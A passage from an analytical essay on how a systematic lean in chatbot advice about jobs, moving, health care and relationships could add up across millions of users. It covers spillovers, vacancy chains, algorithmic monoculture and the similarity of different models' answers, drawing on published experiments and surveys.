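Here *b* is the constant lean, *C* is a shared error that changes from one release to the next and averages zero, and *e* is the person's own error. Across *n* people, the lean adds *nb* to the total but nothing to the variance, because it is constant. In the example, *nb* is 3,000,000 × 2%, or 60,000 fewer people leaving. That is about 70 times the largest standard deviation that independent decisions could produce. The same shortfall occurs every year until somebody corrects the lean.

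Both *b* and *C* can be present at once. In Kopka and colleagues' tests of symptom advice, the share of errors in which the advice was too urgent varied a good deal between ChatGPT versions, but every version leaned towards recommending more care.

A researcher who looked only for correlated errors among one model's users could miss a lean that affected all of them equally, because correlation measures whether people depart from the average together.

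### A small shift in the average

In 1985 the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose separated two questions that doctors often treated as one: why one person rather than another gets a disease, and why the disease is common in a population. He pointed out that many people at small risk can produce more cases than a few people at high risk. In the figures he used for Down's syndrome, mothers under 30 each had a very low risk, but they had 78% of all births and so about half of the affected babies. Mothers aged 40 and over had a far higher risk but had only 13% of the affected babies.

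Something similar could be true of advice. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the 3 million people asking gets an answer forceful enough to settle the matter, and that the other answers lower people's chance of leaving by only 2 percentage points. The forceful answers change 3,000 decisions and the ordinary ones about 60,000, so the forceful answers would have to do 20 times as much harm per decision to do the same total harm. If a developer removed only the forceful answers, most of the affected decisions would still be changed.

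A cause can be important for a population while explaining little about individuals. *Economic and social determinants of disease*, Marmot's commentary on Rose's paper, gives an example from a study of British civil servants. Age, smoking and job grade together accounted for only 7% of the variation between individuals in lung cancer deaths, since most smokers don't die of lung cancer. Yet 95% of the lung cancer deaths were among smokers.

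The effect of advice would be much harder to see than that. If about half of the 10 million people making the decision would leave without the chatbot's advice, whether they had asked it would explain only about 0.03% of the variation in who left.

Rose's argument fits advice less well in one respect. Smoking harms almost everyone who does it, but advice to stay in a job helps some people and hurts others.

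### What the chatbot replaces

The 60,000 figure assumes that the askers would otherwise have had no advice, or advice with no lean. In practice, many would have asked a friend, an online forum or a search engine, and only the difference between the two advisers counts. The table compares some possibilities, keeping the chatbot's own effect at a fall of 2 points:

| What the 3 million askers would otherwise have used | Its effect on the chance of leaving | Difference the chatbot makes | Result |
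|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral search engine | 0 | −2 points | 60,000 fewer leave |
| Friends who lean slightly towards staying | −1.5 points | −0.5 points | 15,000 fewer leave |
| Friends who lean strongly towards staying | −3 points | +1 point | 30,000 more leave |
| A forum that leans towards leaving | +3 points | −5 points | 150,000 fewer leave |

The same chatbot could therefore reduce or increase the number of people who leave, depending on what it replaced.

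In the donation experiment, Maier and colleagues found that the chatbot and the human advisers suggested almost the same average amount, but the chatbot named an amount in 64% of conversations, compared with 33% for the human advisers. Two advisers with the same average recommendation can have different effects if one makes recommendations twice as often.

Replacing many advisers with one also makes errors more alike. If 3 million people ask 3 million different friends, many of the friends' mistakes cancel out. If they all ask one model with the same average lean as the friends, the expected total stays the same, but *r* rises, and the actual total could be much further from the expected one.

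In health care, chatbots seem to add to professional advice more often than they replace it. Among UK chatbot users surveyed for King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026), 36% had used one for health advice as well as contacting a GP or another NHS service, and 21% had used one instead. Not everyone in the second group could realistically have seen a doctor. A quarter of those who used AI for health gave long waits for NHS services as one of their main reasons, so some would otherwise have had no advice for weeks.

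Search engines are also becoming a poor example of life without AI, because many now put an AI-written summary among the results. KFF found that 68% of US adults had used a search engine to look for health information in the past year.

### Delayed changes

As with automatic enrolment, part of the effect may only be a change in timing. Suppose 40,000 of the 60,000 leave a year later than they otherwise would have, and the other 20,000 never leave. The advice then prevents 20,000 job changes, and the delays add 40,000 person-years in jobs that people would already have left.

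Delay can also hide most of the effect from annual statistics. In the first year, 60,000 fewer people leave. In the second year, another 60,000 stay because of the chatbot's advice, but 40,000 of those who stayed in the first year now leave, so the number leaving is only 20,000 lower than it would have been without the advice. Anyone who began counting in the second year would miss two-thirds of the people the advice affects each year.

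Patients in the hospital experiment showed no sign of soon coming back for the prescriptions they hadn't received. Those offered the chatbot were 1.2 percentage points less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks, although this result was only marginally significant and the researchers couldn't see visits elsewhere.

At visits three to six months later, patients who had been offered the chatbot received prescriptions as often as other patients. They were still 1.6 points more likely to have a test, though this result was again marginal. The effect of one conversation may therefore last longer for some decisions than for others.

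### Opposite effects that cancel

Advice can change many decisions even when its net effect is zero. Suppose advice to stay stops 30,000 people from leaving jobs they should leave, and advice to go prompts another 30,000 to leave jobs they should keep. The total number who leave doesn't change, but if each of the 60,000 ends up £2,000 worse off, the loss is £120 million. The welfare formula therefore has to be calculated for each group separately and then summed.

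In the hospital experiment, for example, patients offered the chatbot spent about 7 yuan less per visit on drugs and about 6 yuan more on tests, though these estimates are imprecise. Their total spending hardly changed, so someone who looked only at the hospital's total income might conclude that the chatbot had no effect.

In the King's College London survey, 76% of those who had used AI for health advice said it had at some point encouraged them to seek professional care, but 21% said they had decided against seeking care because of something a chatbot said. The two groups can overlap, because someone may have asked about several problems.

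EMARKETER's *Consumers are letting chatbot advice decide whether they seek care* describes a survey by the insurance marketplace eHealth that found a different balance. Among people who used AI for health, 37% said its advice had led them not to get care, and 30% said it had led them to get it. If both answers are accurate, the advice changed what two-thirds of users did, even though the difference between the two groups is only 7 points.

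These figures don't show whether the right people went. If chatbots err in both directions, as ChatGPT Health did, the number of visits could stay the same while some emergencies go untreated.

### Who asks

People who ask for advice may be closer to undecided than people who don't, so a trial on a random sample of everyone facing a decision could underestimate the effect of advice. Suppose a chatbot's advice changes the decision of one in ten people who are nearly undecided, and nobody else. If 10% of everyone facing the decision are nearly undecided, the trial would find an effect of 1 percentage point. If 20% of the people who ask are nearly undecided, the effect on them is 2 points. With 3 million askers, researchers relying on the trial would expect 30,000 changed decisions when the true number was 60,000.

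There is some evidence that users are often unsure when they ask. In the King's College London survey, 39% of those who used AI for health advice said one of their main reasons was doubt about whether the problem was serious enough for a GP. In KFF's poll, 41% of those who used AI for health information said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional. But other people ask after they have made up their minds, perhaps to hear that they were right, and advice will change fewer of their decisions.

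The same difference makes it risky to scale up results from early users. In the hospital experiment, the patients who chose to use the chatbot were more likely to be young, male, employed and visiting for the first time. If everybody used it and responded as they did, prescriptions would fall by 27 points. If the other 83% responded half as strongly, the average fall would be about 16 points:

0.171 × 27 + 0.829 × 13.5 ≈ 16

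### Looking for the effect in real records

The hospital experiment could detect the effect of AI advice in medical records because access to the advice was random. Trials of smaller effects would need many more people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from about 50% to 48% in the share of people who leave, a trial would need roughly 10,000 people in each group. If only 17% of those offered the chatbot used it, the average fall would be about a third of a percentage point, and each group would need more than 300,000 people.

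Without random assignment, researchers can look for changes over time. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) does this with about 2.8 million US federal civil cases. Plaintiffs without a lawyer brought 11.3% of cases before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 16.9% afterwards. Their share had been rising by less than 0.1 percentage points a year before the release, then rose by about 3 points a year.

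The increase remained after Cohen-Sasson controlled for the pandemic, the court district and the type of case, but he notes that this doesn't show that AI caused it. More direct evidence comes from the wording of complaints in the two categories he studied most closely. Among those not written on a standard form, about 14% showed signs of AI drafting beyond what the same test picked up before 2023.

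Even if AI did cause the increase, its advice may not have been the reason. A chatbot makes a complaint much easier to write, so it may have enabled people to sue who already wanted to. Many of the cases failed, with courts dismissing 61% of the complaints that seemed AI-written and 54% of the others.

Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, report a Gallup survey in which 14% of recent users said AI health advice had led them to skip a visit in the past 30 days. They estimate that this represents 14 million US adults. That seems too high, because 25% of adults had used AI for health, and 14% of that group is about 9 million people. Both figures rely on people knowing what they would have done without the advice, and leave out the extra visits that AI prompted.

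Comparing users with non-users is also unreliable. *Healthcare Utilization, Chronic Condition Management, and Workplace Functioning Among Users* (2026) compares people with long-term illnesses who did and did not use Ash, a mental health chatbot. Among active users, 9.5% reported two or more urgent care visits, compared with 23.3% of non-users. Ash might have helped people avoid urgent care, but people who keep using a mental health app may be better at looking after themselves anyway. The two groups were about equally likely to have visited a family doctor, a specialist, a therapist or an emergency department, so the urgent care result could also be due to chance.

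For jobs, moves and separations, age is likely to distort the comparison. According to Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), 36% of internet users aged 18 to 29 use AI for personal or social purposes, compared with 14% of those aged 65 and over. Younger people also change jobs more often. Suppose that 20% of younger workers and 5% of older ones would leave their job in a given year, and that a chatbot lowers each user's chance by 2 points. If 70% of users and 40% of non-users are young, the comparison comes out like this:

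- **Users:** 0.7 × 18% + 0.3 × 3% = 13.5% leave
- **Non-users:** 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 5% = 11% leave

Users leave more often than non-users, even though the advice makes them less likely to leave. Researchers can adjust for age more easily than for restlessness, ambition or an unhappy marriage, any of which may lead people both to ask for advice and to make a change.

Comparing a whole country before and after chatbots became common avoids that problem, but changes in the economy could also explain any difference. If 2 million of the 10 million people deciding whether to leave would do so in a normal year, 60,000 fewer is a fall of 3%. A hiring slowdown could easily cause a larger fall. Higher interest rates discourage people from moving house, because a new mortgage would cost more than the one they have, and couples who can't afford two homes may put off separating.

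AI may also affect the labour market directly. Someone may stay in a job because AI has made openings scarcer, or because they fear it will, without asking a chatbot for advice. Workers find it hard to know whether AI is responsible for changes in their jobs, according to an account of a survey that began in July 2026 (Fortune, 2026). At the time, US unemployment was 4.1% but the workforce was shrinking, so even the overall state of the job market was hard to judge.

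Comparing people who use the same advice with people who don't becomes harder as more people use it. Marmot points out that if everyone had smoked the same amount, a study within that population would not have identified smoking as a cause of lung cancer. Likewise, if nearly everyone in a country asked the same chatbot, there would be too few non-users to compare them with. Researchers would have to compare them with people in another country or an earlier decade, where wages, house prices and divorce laws would also differ.

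## How one person's choice affects others

Multiplying the number of changed decisions by the average gain or loss gives the total effect of a lean in advice only if one person's choice doesn't affect other people's prospects. Choices in markets for jobs, homes and insurance often do affect them. A job seeker who follows good advice may take a job that somebody else would have had, and an employee who stays in a job keeps a position that a colleague was hoping for. People also copy each other. These spillovers can shrink, enlarge or even reverse the total effect.

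### When everyone gets the same tip

In *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice*, Altmann, Glenny and colleagues (2023) tested what happens as more people receive similar advice. They worked with Denmark's public employment agency, whose website everyone on unemployment benefit must visit at least once a week. From March 2019 the site showed different information to 92,098 job seekers, chosen at random. Some saw the number of vacancies within 50 km in the occupations they had listed in their search profile. Others saw up to three alternative occupations, based on where unemployed people from the same line of work had found jobs. Another group saw both, and a control group saw only general information about the website.

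The researchers also varied the share of people who got advice in each municipality. In ten of Denmark's 98 municipalities nobody got advice, in 44 about 60% did, and in the other 44 about 90% did. Since people look for work across municipal borders, the researchers measured the share with advice in each municipality and its neighbours together. They used official records to follow everyone's working hours and earnings for a year. The table shows the difference from the control group.

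| Share of local job seekers who got advice | Vacancy numbers | Other occupations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50% | hours +9.5%, earnings +8.5% | hours +9.5%, earnings +8.7% | hours +6.6%, earnings +7.8% |
| 50% to 75% | hours +2.6%, earnings +2.1% | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Over 75% | no gain | no gain | no gain |

In areas where few people got advice, suggestions of other occupations raised a person's earnings over the year by about 12,700 kroner. Multiplying that by 1,000 job seekers predicts a total gain of 12.7 million kroner if all of them get the suggestions, but in areas where more than three-quarters of people got advice, the gain disappeared. An ordinary trial that ignored location would have missed this pattern. Across the whole country, showing job seekers vacancy numbers raised their earnings by 1.9%, and suggestions of other occupations had no clear effect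 by the end of the year.

Job seekers with advice lost out where many others had it too, since people with similar profiles saw similar information. Those without advice did not lose out and, if anything, earned slightly more where many others had it, perhaps because some of their rivals had started applying elsewhere. In slides from August 2023, Altmann and colleagues concluded that giving the advice to everyone could not improve everyone's prospects.

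### Signs of crowding in the applications

Job seekers on benefit must log their applications on the same website, so the researchers could compare applications with vacancies in each occupation. The advice changed behaviour only a little. Suggestions raised the share of applications to suggested occupations from 26.5% to about 27.1%. Vacancy numbers instead raised the share to occupations people had already listed, from 52.6% to about 53.4%. Both kinds of advice moved people towards occupations that had more vacancies per job seeker when the experiment began.

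That advantage depended on other people not having the same advice. The published estimates imply that where almost nobody else had it, people who got the advice applied in occupations with about half as many applications per vacancy as the control group faced, but that where 90% had it, they faced about a third more applications per vacancy than the control group.

Most of this reversal comes from the control group facing less competition in places where many people had advice. Competition among people with advice rose only slightly, and the rise was not statistically clear. The application records therefore give less support than they first appear to for the crowding explanation, in which people with advice ended up applying for the same jobs. The fall in earnings gains, however, is clear.

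There are other reasons to be careful with the exact figures. A gain of nearly 9% in earnings is surprisingly large for such a small change in applications. The under-50% estimates also depend on people who lived near the ten municipalities without advice, because the local share could fall that low only there. In their short summary for IZA World of Labor, the researchers put the gains at "more than 5%", which may reflect a later revision. The study is still a discussion paper, listed under 2022 on IDEAS/RePEc's *Steffen Altmann* page.

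*The more, the better?* (Mahlstedt, Sebald and Simon, 2024) is the registry entry for a follow-up trial that may settle some of this. The trial covers about 80,000 Danish job seekers, and either 30% or 75% of people in a municipality get advice. It was due to run until June 2025, and the entry contains no results.

This advice encouraged unemployed people to adjust where they looked for work, so the 8.5% to 9.5% gains don't measure how a chatbot affects someone who already has a job. But a tip about a limited number of openings still loses value as more people receive it, including when it comes from a chatbot. Models tend to recommend AI careers, for example, and the first few people to follow that advice might find good jobs, but if a million people followed it, they could end up competing with each other for those jobs.

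Crowding is also a reason to match advice to the person. In places where few people had advice, suggesting other occupations mostly helped people whose own occupations had few vacancies, and they gained about four times as many hours as others did. Vacancy numbers seemed to help most where demand was already strong, though that difference was less certain. An adviser who suggested other occupations only to people with few vacancies in their own would help those with the most to gain and create less crowding.

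### Gains at other people's expense

More intensive help with job hunting can harm people who don't receive it. In *Estimating Equilibrium Effects of Job Search Assistance*, Gautier, Muller and colleagues (2018) studied an earlier Danish programme, which two counties tested in the winter of 2005–06. Newly unemployed people born in the first half of a month had to attend a two-week job search course and then meet a caseworker every week or two. People born in the second half got the usual help, a meeting every three months.

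After three months, participants were about 9 percentage points more likely than non-participants to have left unemployment. Most evaluations would report only that difference. Gautier and colleagues also compared both groups with trends in other Danish counties. Relative to those trends, participants were 5.9 points more likely to have left unemployment and non-participants were 3.3 points less likely, so more than a third of the apparent benefit came from harm to non-participants.

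The researchers then built a model of the labour market to estimate what would happen if everyone took part. In the model, unemployment rose by about half a percentage point and overall welfare fell, partly because people put more effort into competing for much the same jobs. By contrast, a standard cost-benefit calculation had favoured the programme.

The harm to non-participants is less certain than the benefit to participants. The two counties had volunteered, so they may have differed from the rest of the country in ways the comparison missed. When the researchers used smaller sets of comparison counties, the estimated loss fell to between 1.5 and 2.9 points and was no longer statistically significant. Much of the non-participants' loss may have been a delay, since after a year they were slightly ahead of the trend elsewhere.

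A French experiment avoided the problem of volunteers by randomly setting the share of people offered help in each area. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, divided the labour market into 235 areas and offered intensive job counselling to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of eligible graduates in each. The graduates were all young and had been looking for work for at least six months. About a third of those offered counselling accepted it.

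Eight months later, graduates offered help were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than graduates in the same areas who weren't. But the graduates who weren't offered help were 2.1 points less likely to have a stable job than graduates in areas where nobody was. That leaves a gain of roughly 0.4 points over areas with no offers. The 2.1-point loss was significant only at the 10% level and didn't clearly grow with the share of graduates offered help. It was largest where jobs were scarce. Allowing for other job seekers who may also have lost out, Crépon and colleagues judged that the programme created very few extra jobs for its cost.

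People who got no advice lost out in these two programmes but not in the online experiment, because the programmes made participants search harder, probably for jobs that others nearby wanted too. The online advice redirected applications, which reduced competition in some occupations and increased it in others. A chatbot could likewise take interviews from people who don't use it, if it writes better applications for those who do. If it points all its users to the same few employers, they will mainly compete with each other.

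### Vacancy chains

Advice to stay in a job reduces competition for other jobs, because people who stay don't apply for them. But it also keeps their own jobs from opening up. One departure can let another person move up, which then opens that person's old job. Economists and sociologists call this sequence a vacancy chain.

Suppose a ward manager at a hospital retires. A senior nurse gets her post, a nurse from a local clinic takes the senior nurse's job, and a newly qualified nurse who has been out of work takes the clinic job. If the manager puts off retirement for a year, two people miss a promotion or a move, and a third stays unemployed. None of them asked for advice, and they will probably never know why the job didn't come up.

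The average length of such chains depends on who fills each vacancy. Let *c* be the chance that the person hired leaves behind another job that the employer then fills. Otherwise the chain ends, because the new recruit was out of work or because the employer scraps the old post. The average number of vacancies, including the first, is:

1 + *c* + *c*² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *c*)

If *c* is 0.6, each departure creates 2.5 vacancies on average. If advice persuaded 10,000 people to put off retiring, 25,000 fewer vacancies would appear that year.

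The same multiplier doesn't apply to the 60,000 people in the earlier example who stay in their jobs because of a chatbot, because most people who leave a job take another one. An accountant who moves from a small firm to a bank frees one job and fills another. If she stays, somebody else gets the job at the bank, and that person's old job becomes free instead. Her decision hardly changes the number of vacancies, but it changes who benefits from them.

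Such swaps still matter if people end up in jobs that suit them less well, or if advice that leans towards staying keeps people in junior jobs for too long. The jobs people leave are often easier for newcomers to get than the jobs they move to, so if fewer people move up, newcomers may find it harder to get a junior job.

Italy provides good evidence that people who stay in their jobs can hold back their colleagues. In 2011 the government unexpectedly raised the age at which many workers could draw a pension, and some firms had far more affected employees than others. In *Career Spillovers in Internal Labor Markets* (2023), Nicola Bianchi and colleagues found that where older workers had to delay retirement, their younger coworkers got smaller pay rises and fewer promotions. This happened only in firms with limited room for promotion. A growing firm can create another manager's job even if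 the current manager stays. The older workers in Italy stayed because of a law, but workers who stayed because of advice would block promotions in the same way.

Housing chains are easier to trace because people leave a record of their addresses. Evan Mast (2021) traced 52,000 residents of new apartment buildings in large American cities to their previous homes, identified who had moved into those homes, and repeated the process for six rounds. He estimated that new market-rate housing for 100 people eventually leads 45 to 70 people to move out of neighbourhoods with below-median incomes. The chains therefore reached people who could not have afforded the new apartments.

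Those chains started with newly built homes, which add to the total. A family that moves between two existing homes only swaps one for the other, as the accountant does with jobs. The swap can still be valuable. If a chatbot persuades a retired couple to stay in a five-bedroom house, a small flat remains available for someone else, but a large family may have to go on living in a cramped home.

Advice that leans towards staying with a partner would slightly reduce demand for housing, because a couple who separate usually need two homes instead of one. Other tenants would benefit from lower rents, even if the advice harmed the couple by keeping them in an unhappy relationship.

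### Relying on the same ranking

Competition also affects whether people should share a source of judgement. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that a group can be worse off when everyone uses the most accurate adviser available, even if that adviser has no lean. Monoculture here means that many decision-makers rely on one source.

In their model, several firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. A firm can rank the candidates with a shared algorithm or with its own human adviser, who is less accurate but makes independent mistakes. The firms then choose in random order, each hiring its highest-ranked candidate still available.

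A small example shows how the better tool can produce a worse result. Two firms are choosing from three candidates, one excellent and two ordinary. The algorithm ranks the excellent candidate first 70% of the time, second 15% and third 15%. Each firm's human adviser ranks that candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%. The table shows one firm's chance of hiring the excellent candidate.

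| | This firm uses the algorithm | This firm uses its own adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Other firm uses the algorithm | 42.5% | 40.5% |
| Other firm uses its own adviser | 50.5% | 44% |

This firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm chooses. The other firm faces the same choice, so both use the algorithm, and each has a 42.5% chance. Each would have had a 44% chance if both had used their own advisers.

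Two firms that both use the algorithm hire its top two candidates, so they miss the excellent one only when the algorithm ranks that person third. The chance that one of the firms hires the excellent candidate is 85%, or 42.5% for each firm.

If both use their own advisers, the firm that chooses first succeeds 60% of the time. In the other 40% of cases it takes an ordinary candidate, and the second firm gets a fresh opinion on who is left. Its adviser ranks the excellent candidate first 60% of the time. In another 20% the adviser ranks the excellent candidate second, and half of those times the person ranked above has already gone. The second firm therefore succeeds 70% of the time when the first has failed:

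0.60 + 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.88, or 44% each

Each human adviser is worse than the algorithm, but one can catch the other's mistake, while two firms using the same algorithm both repeat its mistake. The best arrangement in this example is for one firm to use the algorithm and the other its own adviser, in which case one of them hires the excellent candidate 91% of the time. But the firm with the human adviser would do better by switching to the algorithm, so the arrangement wouldn't last.

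### How bad the loss can get

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that monoculture could do harm but left open how much. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, whose first author is Robert Kleinberg rather than Jon, proved a limit. The "price of anarchy" in their title compares the best possible total with the worst total that can result when every firm does what is best for itself:

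price of anarchy = best possible total value ÷ lowest total value when no firm gains by switching adviser

They showed that this ratio is at most 2 for any number of firms and any number of shared or private advisers. In the example above, it is 0.91 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.07.

The proof compares the people each firm would hire in the best arrangement with what happens when firms choose for themselves. When they do, some of those people will already have been hired by firms that chose earlier. If the people already hired make up at least half of the best total value, the firms have together hired at least that much value. If they make up less than half, the rest make up more than half and were still available. Each firm whose person was still available could have switched to the adviser it would use in the best arrangement and done at least as well, on average, as hiring that person. Since no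 firm gains by switching, the firms' total must again be at least half of the best one.

Losing half the possible value would be serious, though Kleinberg and colleagues call the result reassuring. They give an example in which the loss is close to half. In a large pool of candidates, two are valuable and the rest are worth nothing. One source always identifies the best candidate but ranks the rest at random. Another reliably puts both valuable candidates near the top but doesn't show which is better. If every firm uses the first source, they almost always hire only one valuable person between them, yet no firm gains by switching alone. Both sources are shared, so the loss comes from every firm relying on the wrong one, not from sharing itself.

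The limit of 2 holds only if rankings contain errors without a systematic bias against better candidates. For any two candidates in any two places on the list, the right order must be at least as likely as the wrong one. A program that marks down capable applicants because they took time off to raise children could break that condition. The researchers therefore prove a looser limit for biased rankings:

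price of anarchy ≤ 1 + 1 ÷ (1 − *δ*)²

Here the right order must be at least 1 − *δ* times as likely as the wrong one. With no such bias, *δ* is zero and the limit is 2. If the wrong order can be up to twice as likely as the right one, *δ* is 0.5 and the limit rises to 5. With no restriction on the bias, the possible loss grows with the number of firms. These are worst cases rather than forecasts, but they show that a shared lean removes much of the protection that exists when errors are random.

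The model also measures only the value that firms receive. If every firm rejects an applicant for the same mistaken reason, the total doesn't fall as long as the firms find someone just as good. The model assumes that all firms agree on what each candidate is worth, so the result applies better to hiring than to choosing a home or a partner.

### Who gains from a shared ranking

In *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2023), Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg added applicants' own preferences by modeling a market where many applicants and many employers choose each other. They compared what happens when all employers share one assessment of each applicant with what happens when each employer makes its own, equally accurate assessment.

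Under fairly ordinary kinds of error, employers do worse on average when they share an assessment than when they use separate ones. If a good applicant gets an unluckily low score on a shared assessment, every employer sees that score, whereas with separate assessments an applicant whom one employer underrates may still impress another.

When employers share one score for each applicant, applicants as a group more often get the employer they most want. Someone with a high score can expect offers from many employers and pick a favourite. With separate assessments, the same person might impress their third-choice employer but not their first. The gain depends on how highly employers value the applicant and how much risk the applicant can tolerate. Someone who mainly wants to avoid ending up without a job may prefer several independent chances to a single score that decides every application.

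A shared assessment also reduces the advantage of sending many applications. When employers assess applicants separately, each extra application is another chance to impress somebody, but an applicant who scores too low for one employer on a shared assessment is likely to score too low for similar employers. Monoculture can therefore be fairer to people with little time to apply, although it makes a single mistake more harmful.

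The same reasoning can apply when individuals ask a chatbot to rank places to live, courses or employers. If the chatbot leaves out a good employer, nearly all its users will miss that employer too. A user who asks a knowledgeable friend instead may get slightly worse advice but find an opening with far fewer applicants.

### When inertia helps other people

A lean towards the status quo can hurt each person who follows it and still help the group. Benjamin Handel found a case of this in *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets* (2013). He studied a large American firm that changed its health plans and made every employee choose again. In later years, employees stayed in their plan unless they asked to switch. When prices changed, many stayed with plans that no longer suited them. Handel estimated that this inertia cost the average employee about $2,000 a year.

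Helping people to switch sounds like an obvious improvement. The difficulty is that a plan's price depends on who belongs to it. Suppose a generous plan has 50 healthy members who cost $2,000 each and 50 sick members who cost $8,000 each. The average cost is $5,000, and the plan charges that much. A chatbot then points out to the healthy members that a basic plan would be cheaper for them, and 30 of them leave:

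(20 × $2,000 + 50 × $8,000) ÷ 70 ≈ $6,300

The price of the generous plan has to rise by about $1,300. That may drive out people with moderate health problems who valued the better cover, which pushes the price up again. This process is called adverse selection. The 30 who left made a sensible choice for themselves, but part of what they saved was a cost passed on to sicker colleagues. There is an overall loss when people give up insurance that was worth more to them than it cost to provide.

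Handel used his estimates to simulate a policy that greatly reduced inertia. With prices held fixed, employees were better off. Once prices adjusted to the new mix of members, the policy roughly doubled the existing welfare loss from adverse selection, so better individual choices left the group worse off.

This was a simulation based on one employer, so it doesn't show that people should generally stay in bad insurance plans. In later work with Jonathan Kolstad and Johannes Spinnewijn, Handel showed that better-informed choices can raise or lower welfare, depending on how people's costs relate to the value they place on cover. Regulators can reduce the problem by compensating plans that take sicker members. But where prices depend on who joins, a chatbot that removes its users' tendency to stay in their current plans could harm people who never used it.

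### Do quitting, moving and divorce spread?

People may also copy the decisions of those around them. If a chatbot persuades one employee to stay and her example persuades others, the effect of its lean will be larger than the number of users suggests. Let *m* be the number of further people whom each changed decision changes, on average. As long as *m* is less than 1, the total is:

total changed decisions = decisions the advice changes directly ÷ (1 − *m*)

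If *m* is 0.2, the 60,000 people who stay because of a chatbot become 75,000. If *m* is 0.5, they become 120,000. Nobody has a reliable estimate of *m* for chatbot advice, so these numbers show only how much the total depends on *m*.

Divorce, quitting and moving cluster among people who know each other. Using three decades of records from the Framingham Heart Study in Massachusetts, Rose McDermott, James Fowler and Nicholas Christakis (2013) found that people were 75% more likely to divorce if a friend had divorced, and 33% more likely if a friend of a friend had. Will Felps and colleagues (2009) found that employees were more likely to quit when their co-workers felt little attachment to their jobs and were looking for other ones. Konstantin Büchel and colleagues (2020) found in Swiss mobile phone data that people with few local contacts were more likely to move, and that contacts who had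 recently left the area had a particularly strong influence.

Such patterns can arise without anyone influencing anyone else. Friends tend to be alike, so two people with doubts about marriage may become friends long before either divorces. They also share surroundings. If a factory is about to close, its workers will quit at around the same time even if they never speak. And when two friends both make a change, it is hard to tell who influenced whom. Ethan Cohen-Cole and Jason Fletcher illustrated the problem in 2008 by applying similar methods to American teenagers. They found that acne, headaches and even height appeared to spread between friends, although height can't spread that way.

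Better evidence comes from cases where something outside the friendship changes one person's choice. In an experiment by Esther Duflo and Emmanuel Saez (2003), a university offered randomly chosen employees a small payment to attend a fair about retirement benefits. Compared with departments where nobody got the offer, attendance was more than five times as high among employees who got it and three times as high among their colleagues who didn't. Months later, those colleagues had joined the retirement plan at almost the same rate as the employees who were offered money.

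Gordon Dahl, Katrine Løken and Magne Mogstad (2014) found similar influence in fathers' decisions to take paid leave. Norway introduced the leave for fathers whose children were born after a certain date, so the researchers could compare fathers whose children were born just before and just after it. When a man took leave because his child was born after the cutoff, his brothers became about 15 percentage points more likely to take it when they had children, and his co-workers about 11 points more likely.

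Joining a pension plan and taking paid leave are easier and less painful than divorce, and a colleague can pass on useful information about pensions and leave. People may copy each other less when deciding whether to end a marriage, or may copy only the friends whose lives seem to have improved. The evidence therefore supports the idea that copying adds somewhat to the effect of advice that leans one way, but it isn't enough to estimate how much it adds for quitting, moving or separating.

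One person's choice can also push others in the opposite direction from the advice. When fewer people leave a firm, fewer promotions open up, so an ambitious employee has more reason to look elsewhere. One person's decision to stay might therefore encourage a cautious colleague to stay too but lead an ambitious one to leave.

Copying makes the effect of a lean in the advice larger and harder to measure. If chatbot users influence friends who never use one, those friends also change their behaviour, and comparing the two groups will underestimate the effect. Competition can make the effect look too large, as in the Danish programme that looked better partly because non-participants were doing worse. Researchers can separate these effects only if some whole towns or workplaces go without the advice.

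## Loss of variety and slow correction of shared mistakes

When nearly everyone follows the same advice, few people try the alternative and show how it turns out, so a shared mistake can last for decades. Parents kept putting babies to sleep on their fronts long after studies had linked that position to sudden death. Chatbots tend to make stories and product ideas more similar, but it is less certain that they are making people's choices more alike, because hardly anyone has tested their effect on decisions about jobs, partners or homes.

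### How similar are different models' answers?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested whether different models give similar answers to requests that have many good answers. They took 100 requests based on ones people had sent to a chatbot, such as for a motto or a product description, and collected 50 answers to each from each of 25 models. To compare answers, they used a program that turns a text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. The similarity of two lists, *a* and *b*, is:

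similarity = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (length of *a* × length of *b*)

Identical texts score 1 and unrelated texts score close to 0.

In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from two different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. For example, a DeepSeek model and GPT-4o used several of the same phrases to describe a line of iPhone cases. The researchers suggest that the models may have learned from overlapping data or from each other's output, but they couldn't establish the cause because companies keep the details of training private.

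A score of 0.8 is less remarkable than it looks. Jiang and colleagues compared it with the scores for pairs of answers to different requests, which are typically about 0.11. But two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and a rough length, which raises their score even if their ideas differ. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as one describing time as a river and one describing it as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8, compared with at least 61% of all pairs of answers to the same request. Some convergence remains, but much less than the original comparison suggested. A revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the 0.11 figure as a guide to the scale rather than a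 proper baseline.

Neither study shows that models are less varied than people. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river, but people have made that comparison since antiquity. The researchers tried to collect human answers online and gave up because they suspected most participants had used AI to write them.

*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compared models with human readers on a task that involved marking passages in a text. The models agreed with each other several times more than they agreed with the readers. But the models had instructions about what to mark, while the readers marked what they liked as they read, so the shared instructions could account for some of the models' agreement.

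How people ask also affects how varied the answers are. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images, the most common idea's share of answers with a clear central idea fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of different ideas didn't clearly increase. Few people asking whether to quit a job are likely to add an instruction like that.

### Similar wording, ideas and decisions

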